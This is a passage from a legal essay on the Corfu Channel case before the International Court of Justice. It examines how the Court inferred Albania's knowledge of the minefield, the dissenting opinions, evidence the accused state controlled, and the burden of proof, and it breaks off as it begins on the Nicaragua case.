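# The Corfu Channel knowledge standard: what a state must know before it is responsible for failing to warn or prevent

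## The mines in the Corfu Channel and the law of state responsibility

The Corfu Channel case was the first dispute between states to come before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court in The Hague. It arose from a minefield in Albanian waters that wrecked one British destroyer and damaged another in October 1946, killing 44 sailors. Nobody established who had laid the mines. The Court nevertheless held Albania responsible in April 1949, because the Albanian government knew of the minefield and warned no one. Lawyers have since used the judgment to work out what a government owes other countries when it knows of a danger on its territory that someone else created. A government could be in the same position if a private company in its country develops dangerous artificial intelligence.

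### From the gunfire to the minefield

The channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland, and its northern part runs close to the Albanian port of Saranda. The Royal Navy swept a route through it in October 1944 and found no mines. Two checks in early 1945 also found none. By 1946 British warships were using the route without special precautions against mines.

On 15 May 1946, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), an Albanian battery near Saranda fired between 12 and 20 rounds towards the British cruisers *Orion* and *Superb*. The firing lasted twelve minutes and hit neither ship. Britain protested that its ships had a right of innocent passage, meaning they could cross coastal waters in a strait if they did so peacefully. Albania replied that no foreign vessel, naval or merchant, could enter its waters without giving notice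 and getting permission. On 2 August Britain warned that its ships would return fire if fired on again.

The next passage through the channel was partly a test. In September the Admiralty asked its Mediterranean commander whether any ships had used the channel since August, because the government wanted to know whether the Albanians "have learnt to behave themselves". He answered that four ships would go through on 22 October. That day the cruisers *Mauritius* and *Leander* and the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* left the port of Corfu and steamed north in line, with their crews at action stations and their guns in the normal peacetime position.

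*Saumarez* struck a mine off Saranda shortly before three in the afternoon. *Volage* took her in tow, struck another mine a little over an hour later, and still brought her back to Corfu, but *Saumarez* was a total loss. Britain's formal claim put the casualties at 44 dead and 42 injured, though the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, an unofficial summary of the judgment, gives 45 dead.

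Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel again. Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters, but the Royal Navy went ahead on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. On the 13th the minesweepers cut 22 German GY contact mines, which were moored to the seabed by cables and floated below the surface. The damage to the two destroyers matched mines of this type, and the explosions had occurred just where the minefield lay.

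Albania suggested that someone might have laid the minefield after 22 October, in the three weeks before the sweep. The Court thought this too improbable to accept, because it would have meant that at least two similar mines lying fairly close together had survived all the earlier sweeps, and that the destroyers had happened to hit both.

### How the dispute reached the Court

Britain demanded reparations in December 1946, and when Albania denied responsibility, Britain took the matter to the Security Council. A three-member sub-committee examined the evidence but did not settle the dispute, and a Soviet veto blocked a resolution that would have blamed Albania. The Security Council's *Resolution of 9 April 1947* (1947) recommended, without assigning blame, that the two governments immediately refer the dispute to the Court. Eight members voted for it, Poland and the Soviet Union abstained,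 and Britain did not vote.

A Security Council recommendation does not by itself oblige a state to appear before the Court, and Albania was not yet a member of the United Nations. Britain's application, the UK Government's *Letter from British Agent* (1947), therefore also relied on Albania's acceptance of a member's obligations for this dispute, which was the condition for taking part in the Council's discussion. Albania objected that Britain could not start proceedings alone, but the International Court of Justice rejected the objection on 25 March 1948 in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1948).

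The two governments signed a Special Agreement the same day, setting out by consent what they wanted the Court to decide. It contained two questions. Was Albania responsible under international law for the explosions of 22 October and the resulting damage and deaths, and did it owe compensation? And had the Royal Navy violated Albanian sovereignty, either by the passage of 22 October or by the November sweep, so that Britain owed Albania satisfaction? (Satisfaction is a remedy for an affront that money does not fit, such as an apology or a formal declaration that a wrong occurred.)

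The first question was whether Albania was responsible for the explosions, which is wider than whether it had laid the mines. The Court could therefore answer yes without identifying who laid them.

### Three accusations, one of them proved

Britain argued in the alternative that Albania had laid the minefield, had connived at its laying, or had at least known about it.

Britain hardly argued its allegation that Albania had laid the mines. Albania pointed out that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain offered no evidence to the contrary. The Court spent little time on the allegation.

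Connivance means agreeing to or acquiescing in someone else's wrongful act, and Britain argued it in earnest. It claimed that two Yugoslav warships, the *Mljet* and the *Meljine*, had laid the minefield shortly before 22 October with Albania's cooperation. Its main witness, the former Yugoslav naval officer Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik, and that the vessels had left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. Britain added that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with GY mines and that it had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania in July 1946.

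The Court held that such a grave charge needed more certainty than Britain had supplied. Kovacic had not seen anyone lay mines off Saranda, and much of the rest of his account came from other people. Britain had not proved that Yugoslavia owned any GY mines, and a treaty of alliance does not show that the allies committed a crime together. The Court dealt even more briefly with a suggestion by one of Albania's lawyers that Greece had laid the mines, since he admitted that he had no proof. It concluded that those who laid the mines "remain unknown".

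Britain won on the remaining issue, Albania's knowledge. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. It inferred this from Albania's close watch on the channel, its conduct afterwards, and what lookouts on the coast could see. The Court thus found that the government actually knew of the minelaying, and did not base Albania's responsibility on what it *should* have known.

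Connivance and knowledge were separate accusations that required different proof, even though a government that watches mines being laid in its waters and keeps quiet may seem to be acquiescing. Britain had to show some collusion between Albania and the people who laid the mines to prove connivance, while knowledge required only proof that Albania was aware of what they had done. Albania breached its obligations by notifying no one of the minefield and making no attempt to warn the approaching ships, failures the Court called "grave omissions".

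### The votes and the bill

The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5 and, on the second question, cleared Britain over the October passage by 14 votes to 2. The channel connected two parts of the high seas and ships used it for international navigation, so Albania could not close it to warships in peacetime or require prior permission. Its tense relations with Greece would only have justified regulating their passage. Britain's wish to test Albania's reaction did not make the passage unlawful, because Albania had been denying a right that Britain was entitled to use.

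All sixteen judges, including the British judge, found that Britain's November sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, and they rejected Britain's defence that it had to secure the mines as evidence. They treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, but not as an excuse. Albania had not asked for money for the violation, and its only remedy was the Court's declaration.

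The judges put off the amount Albania owed to a later stage. Albania argued that the Special Agreement gave the Court no power to fix a sum, and it stayed away from the hearing. Two Dutch naval experts checked the British figures. In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949), the judges awarded £843,947 by 12 votes to 2:

| Item | Award |
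|---|---|
| Loss of *Saumarez* | £700,087 |
| Damage to *Volage* | £93,812 |
| Pensions, medical treatment and other costs of the deaths and injuries | £50,048 |

The experts had valued the loss of *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed.

Britain took far longer to collect the compensation than to win it. In March 1950, a minister told the House of Commons that the government would discuss payment with Albania "at an early date" (Hansard, 1950). Albania offered £40,000 later that year, and Britain turned it down. Meanwhile, gold that German forces had looted from Rome in 1943, and that Albania claimed, stayed in a vault in London. The two governments reached a deal only in May 1992, after communist rule in Albania had ended. Britain agreed to release about 1,574 kilograms of the gold, and Albania agreed to pay $2 million, which it did in 1996.

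### When a state answers for harm that others cause

Albania owed compensation for the mines in the Corfu Channel even though no one could prove that it had laid them or helped to lay them. The basis for this is the law of state responsibility, the general rules on when a state has committed an international wrong and what follows. The standard statement of these rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify international law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrong when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes under international law.

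Attribution is the rule that decides whether conduct counts as the state's own. A state acts only through people, and the law treats the official conduct of all its organs, from ministers and courts to local authorities, as the state's. That conduct may be an omission, meaning a failure to do what the law required. The Commission sees no difference in principle between acts and omissions, and its commentary uses Albania's silence about the mines as an example. That silence was attributable to Albania without any special rule, because the people who could have given the warning were Albanian officials.

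As a general rule, what private people do is not the act of the state, even if they are its citizens and live on its territory. The International Law Commission reasons that responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organisation, and that people who act on their own account, without prompting from any public authority, are autonomous. One exception is article 8 of the Commission's text, under which private conduct counts as the state's if the person was in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that operates in a country with no such link to the government falls under the general rule.

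A government may nevertheless have its own duty to prevent or respond to what private people do, and if it fails in that duty, the omission is its own. This idea is older than the Corfu case. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border between Greece and Albania. A commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state was responsible for a political crime against foreigners on its territory only if it had neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent the crime and bring the criminals to justice.

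The Tehran hostages case of 1980 shows both parts of the rule. Militants overran the United States embassy in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the attack itself as Iran's act, because there was too little evidence that the militants were acting on Iran's behalf. But Iran was obliged to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy, and it was responsible for its authorities' failure to do so.

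How much a state must do is usually measured by due diligence, which requires a reasonable effort to prevent the harm and can be met even if the harm occurs. What counts as reasonable depends on the obligation and the circumstances. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change links due diligence under the Paris Agreement to each state's responsibilities and capabilities. The law firm Freshfields, in *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, adds that the duty to protect the climate system includes regulating private actors. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges did not need to measure Albania's effort because it had made none.

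The Court did need to decide what Albania knew. If Albania had laid the mines itself, its knowledge would hardly have been a separate issue. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intention or fault, and a state of mind matters only if the particular obligation requires it. The obligation that the Court applied to Albania expressly requires knowledge, since a state must not "allow knowingly" the use of its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The requirement is also practical, because officials cannot warn ships about a minefield they have never heard of. The Court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in waters it controlled. Because the minelayers were unidentified and collusion was unproved, Britain's claim depended entirely on showing that the Albanian government knew about the mines.

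## How the Court found that Albania knew

Britain had no direct evidence that any Albanian official knew about the mines. No one who had seen the mines being laid came forward, and Albania held any reports from its coastal posts. On page 18 of the judgment, the Court took a position between presuming that a government knows what happens in its own waters and dismissing the claim for lack of direct proof.

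### What control of the coast proves

The International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew. It held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, or that it knew who was behind the act. Nor does control alone create prima facie responsibility, meaning liability that stands unless the state rebuts it, or shift the burden of proof. Britain therefore still had to prove that Albania knew.

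Albania could not simply plead ignorance, however. Other states may ask a government to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and the government cannot just reply that it knows nothing about the act or who committed it. It may have to say, "up to a certain point", how it used its means of information and inquiry. The judges did not define that point, and they attached no penalty to a poor explanation.

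Control does affect what kind of evidence a court will accept. Because a state has exclusive control within its borders, the victim of a wrong committed there often cannot obtain direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse" to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence, and gave such evidence special weight where a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion. Britain could thus rely on gunfire, telegrams and lines of sight, but the inferences drawn from them had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

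The Court found in this way that Albania had actual knowledge of the minelaying. In the authoritative French text of the judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Affaire du Détroit de Corfou* (1949), the Court concluded that the minelaying could not have escaped the Albanian government's knowledge. The judges used the phrase "ought to have known" only when explaining, on page 18, what control of territory does not prove.

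The majority inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying from its conduct before and after the explosions, and from the fact that people on the coast could have seen the mines being laid. Several other judges thought that neither was enough to prove knowledge.

### Albania's conduct before and after the explosions

Albania had watched the channel closely since at least May 1946. Its delegate told the Security Council so in February 1947, and its diplomatic notes demanded that foreign ships get permission to pass. One note referred to a "General Order" under which the coastal commander had fired towards the British cruisers on 15 May. On 29 October, a week after the explosions, shots were also fired at a tug and barges belonging to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency. By the hearing, both sides agreed that the minefield had been laid recently, so the International Court of Justice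 reasoned that someone must have laid it during the period of close watch. From this, it concluded only that Albania's claim of ignorance was "a priori somewhat improbable".

Dissenting judges objected even to this cautious step. Badawi Pasha (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, argued that Albania's delegate had been talking about Greek raiders who landed from small boats, and that men on guard against landings will not necessarily notice minelaying at night some distance offshore. Winiarski, in *Opinion dissidente de M. Winiarski*, questioned the quality of the watch. He pointed out that the commander of the coastal defences was away around 22 October, that his stand-in did not seem particularly competent, and that the posts kept little watch by day and even less at night. But he also noticed that Albania had contradicted itself by boasting of its vigilance in the Security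 Council and then telling the Court that it had no means of knowing what went on off its own coast.

On 22 October the look-outs at St George's Monastery, on a hill above the channel, reported the British warships to the coastal command almost two hours before *Saumarez* struck her mine. The posts could therefore detect and report large ships in line in daylight, but how well they worked at night is an open question.

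The stand-in, Captain Ali Shtino, told the judges what orders he had received when he took over shortly before the explosions. The look-out posts were to inform him of every movement in the channel, "and that no action would be taken on our part". The Court noted this reply without saying what it proved. Ečer (1949) complained in *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* that a reader can only guess that the majority took it as an instruction to leave the minelayers alone. Ečer was a Czechoslovak law professor whom Albania had appointed as a judge for this case because the Court had no Albanian judge. He pointed out that Shtino had been answering a question about the gunfire of 15 May, and that the natural purpose of the order was to prevent a repetition. This is the better reading of the words about taking no action. The order still helps Britain, though, because it required the look-outs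 to report any strange ship they saw.

The Court gave more weight to what Albania did afterwards. Albania sent the United Nations Secretary-General telegrams on 13 and 27 November protesting strongly against the British sweep. The first did not mention that there were mines in Albanian waters, and the second did not protest against whoever had laid them, although minelaying without Albania's consent would have been a far graver violation of its sovereignty than the sweep. Even then, Albania did not notify shipping of the minefield. Greece immediately set up a commission of inquiry into the explosions, but Albania opened no inquiry or criminal investigation. The Court found this conduct hard to reconcile with ignorance, and thought it would make sense if Albania had known about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

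Judges on the dissenting side most often replied that Albania's government was inexperienced. Judge Zoričić, in a declaration printed with the judgment, observed that the government was new and had no practice in international affairs, so its attitude proved little. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, added that it had no experts in international law to advise it, and thought it unfair to build a case on mistakes in its letters. Badawi Pasha compared Albania to a suspect in a criminal trial, who may behave awkwardly or protest too much even when innocent. He thought a government's behavior is even harder to interpret, because it may reflect a compromise between officials or advice from a foreign ally. He also considered the British notes peremptory, since they announced the sweep without asking for Albania's consent or inviting it to send an observer.

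Ečer disputed the facts. He wrote that, according to the documents before the Court, Albania first learned of the minefield's discovery from a British note of 9 December. Albania replied on 21 December, expressing profound regret and calling the minelaying inhuman. Ečer argued that announcing newly discovered minefields was the job of the Central Mine Clearance Board in London, which the great powers had set up after the war. He also said the majority had left out facts in Albania's favour, such as its agreement in principle to a sweep and its proposal for a mixed commission to decide the area to be swept.

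Some of these replies are stronger than others. The sweep of 13 November lasted until nearly nightfall, and Albania's telegram of protest is dated the same day, so the lack of any mention of the mines is weak evidence. The telegram of 27 November is harder to excuse. Krylov himself described the British squadron as operating in full view of the Albanian coast for two days, and it is difficult to believe that officials in Saranda needed another four weeks and a British note to find out what the minesweepers had been doing. Inexperience may explain the clumsy letters, and the London board's duties may explain the missing notice to shipping, but neither explains why the government made no inquiry after two warships had blown up beside one of its ports.

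Timing is a larger difficulty. Albania's duty to warn depended on what it knew before the explosions, and most of this conduct came after them. If Albanian officials had known nothing until 22 October and then begun to suspect that an ally had mined their waters, they would have had the same reasons to protest about the sweep, open no inquiry and keep quiet about the mines. Albania's later behaviour therefore suggests that it had something to hide, but does not show when it learned of the mines.

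### What the look-outs could have seen

The judges needed evidence from the time of the minelaying, and they looked for it in the geography of the coast. The shipping channel runs close to the Albanian shore, and hills overlook the entrance to Saranda Bay. Albania said it had look-outs at Cape Kiephali, a headland north of the minefield, and at St George's Monastery to the south. The best viewpoint was Denta Point, which lies between them and juts out towards the minefield, but Britain never proved that Albania had a post there in 1946.

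The International Court of Justice appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, to advise it. They concluded that surface ships had carefully placed the mines in two rows, which would stop vessels drawing ten feet or more from passing through the channel or entering the bay. At six knots, the minelayers would have spent between two and two and a half hours in the waters between Cape Kiephali and the monastery. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have passed at about that distance between Denta Point and the monastery.

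In their first report, of 8 January 1949, the officers were sure that people ashore would have noticed the operation in daylight, but less sure about the night. Trials at a naval base had shown that under good conditions the noise of mines moving on a ship's rails carried faintly for about 1,200 metres, and the splash for only about 650. In less favourable conditions nobody on the coast would have heard anything. The judges found this report inconclusive and sent the officers to Saranda, though only two went because the Norwegian was ill.

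On the evening of 28 January they carried out a test at the monastery. One of them climbed the hill with the experts of the two governments, while the other sailed along the line of the eastern row of mines in a motor ship 27 metres long. The ship sat very low in the water, had no bridge, wheelhouse or funnel, and showed no lights. There was no moon. The party on the hill heard the motor at 1,800 metres. They caught sight of the ship at 670 metres, lost it behind some trees, and picked it up again at about 800. After that they could follow it until it was about 1,900 metres away. (The English text of the judgment gives the distance of the first sighting as 570 metres, but the International Court of Justice has 670 in its French text, which agrees with the officers' own report.)

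The visit also cast some doubt on Albania's account of its night watch. Albanian officials told the party that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night and watched the sea only by day. That evening, two soldiers with rifles stopped the party on its way up the hill. The monastery had a telephone and a look-out tower with benches. At Denta Point the officers found trenches, machine-gun positions and a newspaper from September 1948, and they inferred that guards had been there until that month. But this is weak evidence that guards were there in October 1946, and the Court treated the post as unproved.

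The two officers then said it was "indisputable" that the coastguards must have noticed the minelaying, provided that there was a normal look-out at Cape Kiephali, Denta Point and the monastery, that the men had binoculars, and that the weather was normal for the area. Ečer objected that the opinion would have no basis if any one of these conditions failed. Nobody had established that there was a look-out at Denta Point or what the weather was like.

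The majority tried to manage without Denta Point. They took from the report that look-outs at Cape Kiephali would have seen ships laying mines from north to south, and that look-outs at both Cape Kiephali and the monastery would have seen ships working from the south. This is simpler than what the officers had told them. Three members of the Court had put further questions after the visit, and in their replies of 12 February the officers went through the routes that the minelayers might have taken. For ships that came and left by the same end of the channel, their answers to the International Court of Justice were as follows:

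| Route in and out | Direction of laying | Cape Kiephali | St George's Monastery | Denta Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the north and back | North to south | Would see the ships | Might miss the operation | Must see the ships |
| From the north and back | South to north | Would see the ships | Must see the ships | Must see the ships |
| From the south and back | North to south | Would see nothing | Might miss the operation | Must see the ships |
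| From the south and back | South to north | Would see nothing | Must see the ships | Must see the ships |

The third row shows a gap in the majority's reasoning. If ships came from the south and laid their mines on the way back, the only look-outs certain to notice them were at a post that may not have existed. This route would also have been sensible, because ships leaving southwards would not have had to cross their own mines. To reach the minefield, they would have had to follow the channel close along the Greek coast. The Court could hardly rule this out, since it had just held that the minelayers were unknown and that nobody had proved they were Yugoslavs coming from the north.

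Zoričić overstated the experts' finding when he wrote that, in their view, only the post at Denta Point was bound to have observed the minelaying. They had said the same of the monastery if the laying began from the south. In that case, to line up their first mine, the ships would have had to take bearings from a point well beyond the end of the row, much closer to the monastery than any mine was. This also weakens Zoričić and Krylov's objection that the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery and therefore out of sight. The distance is correct, and the test ship did disappear from view at about the position of the southernmost mine, but the minelaying ships would have come closer than that.

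Krylov also complained that the test conditions were ideal. The night was calm and clear, and the men on the hill were expecting the ship and knew when it had left Saranda. A bored sentry who expected nothing would have done worse. But the ship was also harder to spot than a real minelayer, which would have been larger, would normally have given off smoke, and would probably have shown some light while its crew worked on deck. The test does not show which of these differences matters more.

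The date and the weather remained unknown. Britain suggested that the mines were laid on about 20 or 21 October, but Badawi Pasha saw nothing to exclude any other day since 15 May. The naval officers could not give even an approximate date from the condition of the mines. The uncertain date hardly affects the argument about Albania's close watch, which covered the whole period, but it matters a great deal for visibility. The officers defined normal weather as a sky less than half covered, visibility of 20 miles, a slight easterly breeze and no rain or fog. Badawi Pasha replied that October weather is often far from normal.

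The officers' first report contains a good answer to the dissenting judges' argument about rain and fog, but the majority did not use it. The minelayers could not have placed two accurate rows of mines without seeing landmarks on the coast to take bearings from, and objects are much easier to make out looking out to sea than looking towards land. Weather thick enough to hide the ships would probably have hidden the landmarks too. This does not settle whether the ships could be seen in the dark, because a hill is easier to find at night than a small ship.

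Even a look-out who saw the ships might not have understood what they were doing. Zoričić had asked the officers whether they meant that the coastguards must have seen the mines being launched, or only the ships. They answered that the ships would, or must, have drawn the posts' attention. He concluded that nothing showed that men who merely watched some vessels pass ought to have realised that the vessels were laying mines. This objection is serious, and Shtino's orders only partly answer it. Under those orders, the posts were supposed to report unknown ships moving about for two hours beside a port, in waters that Albania had closed to foreigners without a permit, but such a report would not have shown that the ships were laying mines.

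Britain's own counsel had conceded much of this. In his closing speech, Sir Frank Soskice, the Solicitor-General, accepted that the local authorities might have been unaware of the minelaying. Ečer reminded his colleagues of this three times, but the majority did not mention it. The concession did little harm to Britain's case at the time, because Britain's preferred theory was that the governments in Belgrade and Tirana had arranged the minelaying between them, which they could have done without the coastguards seeing anything. After the Court rejected that theory, the coastguards were the main way the Albanian government could have found out.

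### Kovacic and the failed case on connivance

The theory of an arrangement between governments rested largely on the account of Karel Kovacic, the former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen two warships loading mines at Sibenik. He said he had passed the ships in a launch on an October afternoon and had looked at them again at dusk from the terrace of a house owned by a man named Keric. The Court's naval officers also went to Sibenik and retraced his steps.

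The officers partly confirmed Kovacic's account. Someone in a launch could have seen the ships and the loading of the mines, but not that the mines were freshly painted, because the ships were in the shadow of the hills at that hour. From Keric's terrace the ships were out of sight wherever they were moored, and only the smoke from a funnel showed above the land. Kovacic had also said that it grew too dark to see the ships leave. In the test, a ship of the same class became clearly visible from the terrace only when it left the cove. The officers also found that a ship of this class could carry 18 to 20 GY mines, the type found off Saranda, and that the storage tunnels at Sibenik were large enough to hold them.

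Krylov wrote that the visit had deprived Kovacic's testimony of any value, but the officers' report did not go that far. They had concluded that the ships were suitable for the job and that he could have watched the loading. But even a perfect witness to events at Sibenik could not say what happened off Saranda, several hundred kilometres to the south. Kovacic could only repeat what an officer, whom he would not name, had heard from someone else about those events. Krylov called this hearsay in the second degree. Britain also filed a statement by Pavlov, a deserter from a Yugoslav merchant ship, who had seen a similar warship further down the coast in October. The judges did not think it necessary to hear him.

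Yugoslavia was not a party to the case, but it let Albania submit Yugoslav documents in reply to Britain's evidence. The International Court of Justice accepted them with reservations but did not assess their weight, which was unnecessary because Britain's evidence had already failed.

### Whether weak proof of connivance rules out knowledge

Badawi Pasha agreed that connivance was unproved, and he turned this against the finding of knowledge. He counted seven circumstances on which Britain had relied to show collusion:

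- The mines lay in front of Saranda Bay, in Albanian waters.
- Albania behaved afterwards like a state embarrassed by an inconvenient discovery.
- Albania and Yugoslavia had possible motives, and no other country had both a motive and the means.
- The mines were of a type that Yugoslavia possessed.
- The two allies were so close that Yugoslavia would not have acted without telling Albania.
- There was a serious risk that someone on the coast would see the minelaying.
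- Nobody would have dared to run that risk without Albania's consent.

The Court had held that these circumstances left collusion a matter of conjecture, yet it relied on two of them, Albania's conduct and the view from the coast, to find that Albania knew about the mines. Badawi Pasha objected that Britain had inferred this knowledge from Albania's alleged conspiracy to lay the mines, so evidence too weak to prove the conspiracy could not prove the knowledge either. In his view, the two could be separated only by disregarding Yugoslavia and assuming that an unknown party had laid the mines. Britain would then have needed something close to physical proof that the coastguards had seen the operation, as well as evidence of when Albania learned of it, and it had neither.

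The Court had answered on page 18 that it was asking whether Albania knew of the minelaying "independently of any connivance", and that the facts supporting an inference of knowledge may differ from those that bear on connivance.

Evidence too weak to prove connivance can still prove knowledge. Albania could not have connived in the minelaying without knowing about it, but it could have known without conniving, so knowledge is at least as probable on any evidence. Similarly, a witness who places a man in the room during a theft may prove that he saw it without proving that he helped. The case on connivance had also failed largely because Britain could not show who laid the mines, and Albania could have known about them whoever laid them. Ečer pointed out that the Court had considered collusion only with Yugoslavia, although Britain's final submission was not limited to Yugoslavia. The Court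 had therefore not rejected every form of Albanian involvement.

But Badawi Pasha also made a more limited point that was right. If the Albanian government could have learned of the mines only through a pact with Yugoslavia, its knowledge was as uncertain as the pact. The majority therefore needed another way for the government to have found out, and the look-outs were the only one available. The Court's reply that the facts "may differ" is true of Kovacic, the supply of GY mines and the treaty of alliance, none of which it used to prove knowledge. It is only half true of the view from the coast. Britain had eventually argued that the risk of being seen would have deterred any outsider from laying the mines. The majority used the same sight lines to infer that the coastguards actually saw the mines being laid, which needs more support.

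Winiarski argued that a finding of knowledge led back to collusion. If Albania knew of the mines, he wrote, it knew when and how someone had laid them, and no doubt who. Neither step follows. A sentry may report vessels off the coast without knowing whose they are, and a government may know exactly who mined its waters without having had any part in the decision. Winiarski was more persuasive when he said that the accusation of knowledge was as grave as the accusation of collusion and required the same certainty.

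### How far the inference survives

The majority did not use Britain's strongest argument, because they had chosen to leave connivance aside. If the minelayers had Albania's agreement, Albania knew about the mines. If they did not, they spent two hours or more within sight of a coast whose garrison had recently fired on passing cruisers. Albania was ignorant only if outsiders took that risk and went undetected, which one can think unlikely without deciding whether Albania colluded.

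Ečer also gave reasons to doubt that Albania knew. Albania and Britain were negotiating to establish diplomatic relations in 1946, so Albania had good reason to prevent an incident. And if it had known about the mines, it had three weeks between the explosions and the sweep to remove the evidence. This last argument is weak, since Albania had no navy, and Ečer himself had noted, when setting out the British claim, that it could not remove the mines. He made a better point about timing. If the mines were laid on the last possible night, as the majority were prepared to assume, the coastal command had to know about it by about one o'clock the next afternoon. Shtino, the acting commander, swore that he had known nothing, and the majority neither discussed his denial nor gave a reason to disbelieve it.

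On this evidence Albania probably knew. The look-outs gave the government a way of finding out, and its later silence suggests that it had received more than a report of unidentified ships. But the evidence may still leave room for reasonable doubt. Ships could have come up from the south on a dark night and laid their mines on the way back, while the men at the monastery slept or took no interest. The government could then have kept quiet because it suspected an ally, or because it did not know what else to do. Badawi Pasha quoted a rule that circumstantial evidence succeeds only when every other explanation would be wholly astonishing, and this explanation is not astonishing, though it requires some luck and a poor watch.

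The most vulnerable part of the Court's finding is thus the degree of certainty it claimed. Winiarski thought the judges had made the case harder than necessary. He would have treated Albania's failure to investigate the explosions as a separate ground of responsibility, which would not have required proof of what the look-outs saw.

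## Proof when the accused state controls the evidence

Albania denied knowing about the mines, and it held any reports its look-outs had sent from the coast. Any state accused of knowing about a danger on its territory similarly controls most of the files and witnesses that could show what its officials knew. Britain first tried to solve this problem by taking the evidence itself. In 1949 the Court responded to the problem by letting Britain rely more freely on inference.

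### Evidence that Britain took and evidence that it kept back

The British sweep of November 1946 was partly meant to collect evidence. Britain sent two of the 22 mines to Malta for experts to examine, and a French naval officer, Commander Mestre, observed the sweep on the day the minesweepers found the mines. Britain admitted that it had acted against Albania's clear wishes and without the consent of the international mine-clearance organisations. Its main defence was that it had to secure the *corpora delicti*, the physical evidence of the wrong, before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove it.

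British counsel defended this on two legal grounds: self-help, and a new version of the doctrine of intervention under which a state could seize evidence on another's territory to put it before an international court. The International Court of Justice rejected both. It saw the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force", and added that only the most powerful states could use it in this form, which might easily pervert international justice. It rejected self-help because independent states must respect one another's territory.

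The judges nevertheless relied on what the sweep had found. They used the type, age and position of the mines to connect the explosions to the minefield, and they did not discuss whether to exclude this evidence because Britain had obtained it unlawfully. Without the sweep, Britain could hardly have shown that there was a minefield for Albania to know about. The only consequence for Britain was a declaration that it had violated Albanian sovereignty. A government with a strong navy might accept that consequence to get the evidence, but a small country whose ships blew up off the coast of a great power could not carry out such a sweep.

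Britain also withheld evidence. Albania argued that the passage of 22 October was not innocent, partly because the warships had orders to observe its coastal defences. The commander of *Volage* wrote in a report the next day that the ships had made the most of their chance to study those defences at close range, and he referred to XCU ("Exercise Corfu"), the naval order for the passage. The Court asked Britain to produce the order under Article 49 of its Statute, which allows the Court to call for documents and requires it to take formal note of any refusal. Britain's agent refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the British witnesses declined to answer questions about the order.

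The International Court of Justice held that it could not draw any conclusion from the United Kingdom's refusal to produce its naval order that differed from what the actual events suggested. The British agent said the order dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the coast. The commander of *Volage* had testified that it listed positions from which the ships might come under fire, but the Court did not infer from this that the ships had been told to reconnoitre. It also gave weight to the fact that none of the four ships had reacted against the coast, even after two of them struck mines. The Court found the ships' observations of the coastal defences after the explosions justified because the commanders had reason to fear another attack.

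Krylov disagreed and concluded that Britain had misused its right of passage. He cited an admiral's report showing that the squadron had been observing the defences for some time before the explosions gave it that excuse. He also noted that Britain had withheld XCU despite the Court's decision of 14 December 1948. But even he based his conclusion on what the ships did and drew no inference from the refusal.

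Albania had some reason to feel that the Court treated the two sides unequally. The Court counted Albania's failure to mention the mines in its telegrams against it, but drew no conclusion against Britain from its failure to produce its orders. But Albania's telegrams were part of its conduct in 1946, and the judges asked what would explain them, as they would with any other fact. Britain withheld its orders during the proceedings, and a navy may keep its orders secret whatever they contain. Accepting secrecy as an excuse is still a problem, because every government can use it.

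### Inference, silence and the burden of proof

A court can help a party that lacks access to the evidence in several ways, which lawyers often confuse:

- It can make freer use of inference, drawing conclusions from the facts that the party does have. Britain won in this way.
- It can draw an adverse inference, which means treating a refusal to answer or to produce a document as a sign that the answer or document would have been damaging.
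- It can reverse the burden of proof, so that the accused state loses unless it disproves the accusation.

When the evidence is too thin to settle the question, the accusing state still loses under freer inference, but the accused state loses under a reversed burden. An adverse inference adds to the evidence without shifting the burden. The Court accepts freer inference. It has left room for adverse inferences but has been very reluctant to draw them from withheld documents, and it has repeatedly refused to reverse the burden as a general rule.

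Quincy Wright, an American professor writing in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1949, doubted that the distinction meant much in practice. The Court had let Britain prove knowledge with evidence that would not have been enough to prove complicity, and he thought this had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". He suggested that the difference between proving knowledge and proving complicity might rest on two presumptions: that a state knows what happens on its territory, and that states, like individuals, do not commit wrongful acts. But he recognised that the Court's distinction was subtler, because it had refused to presume knowledge from control of territory.

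Albania ended up needing an innocent explanation for its conduct, as Wright said, but so does anyone who faces a strong circumstantial case, whoever bears the burden of proof. To see whether the burden had shifted, we need a case in which a state faces the same accusation on weaker evidence.

### The arms traffic through Nicaragua

In Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the Court decided in 1986, the United States justified its military activities against Nicaragua as collective self-defence, partly on the ground that Nicaragua was sending arms to the guerrillas in El Salvador. Nicaragua accepted that weapons might be crossing its territory, but denied that this was official policy.

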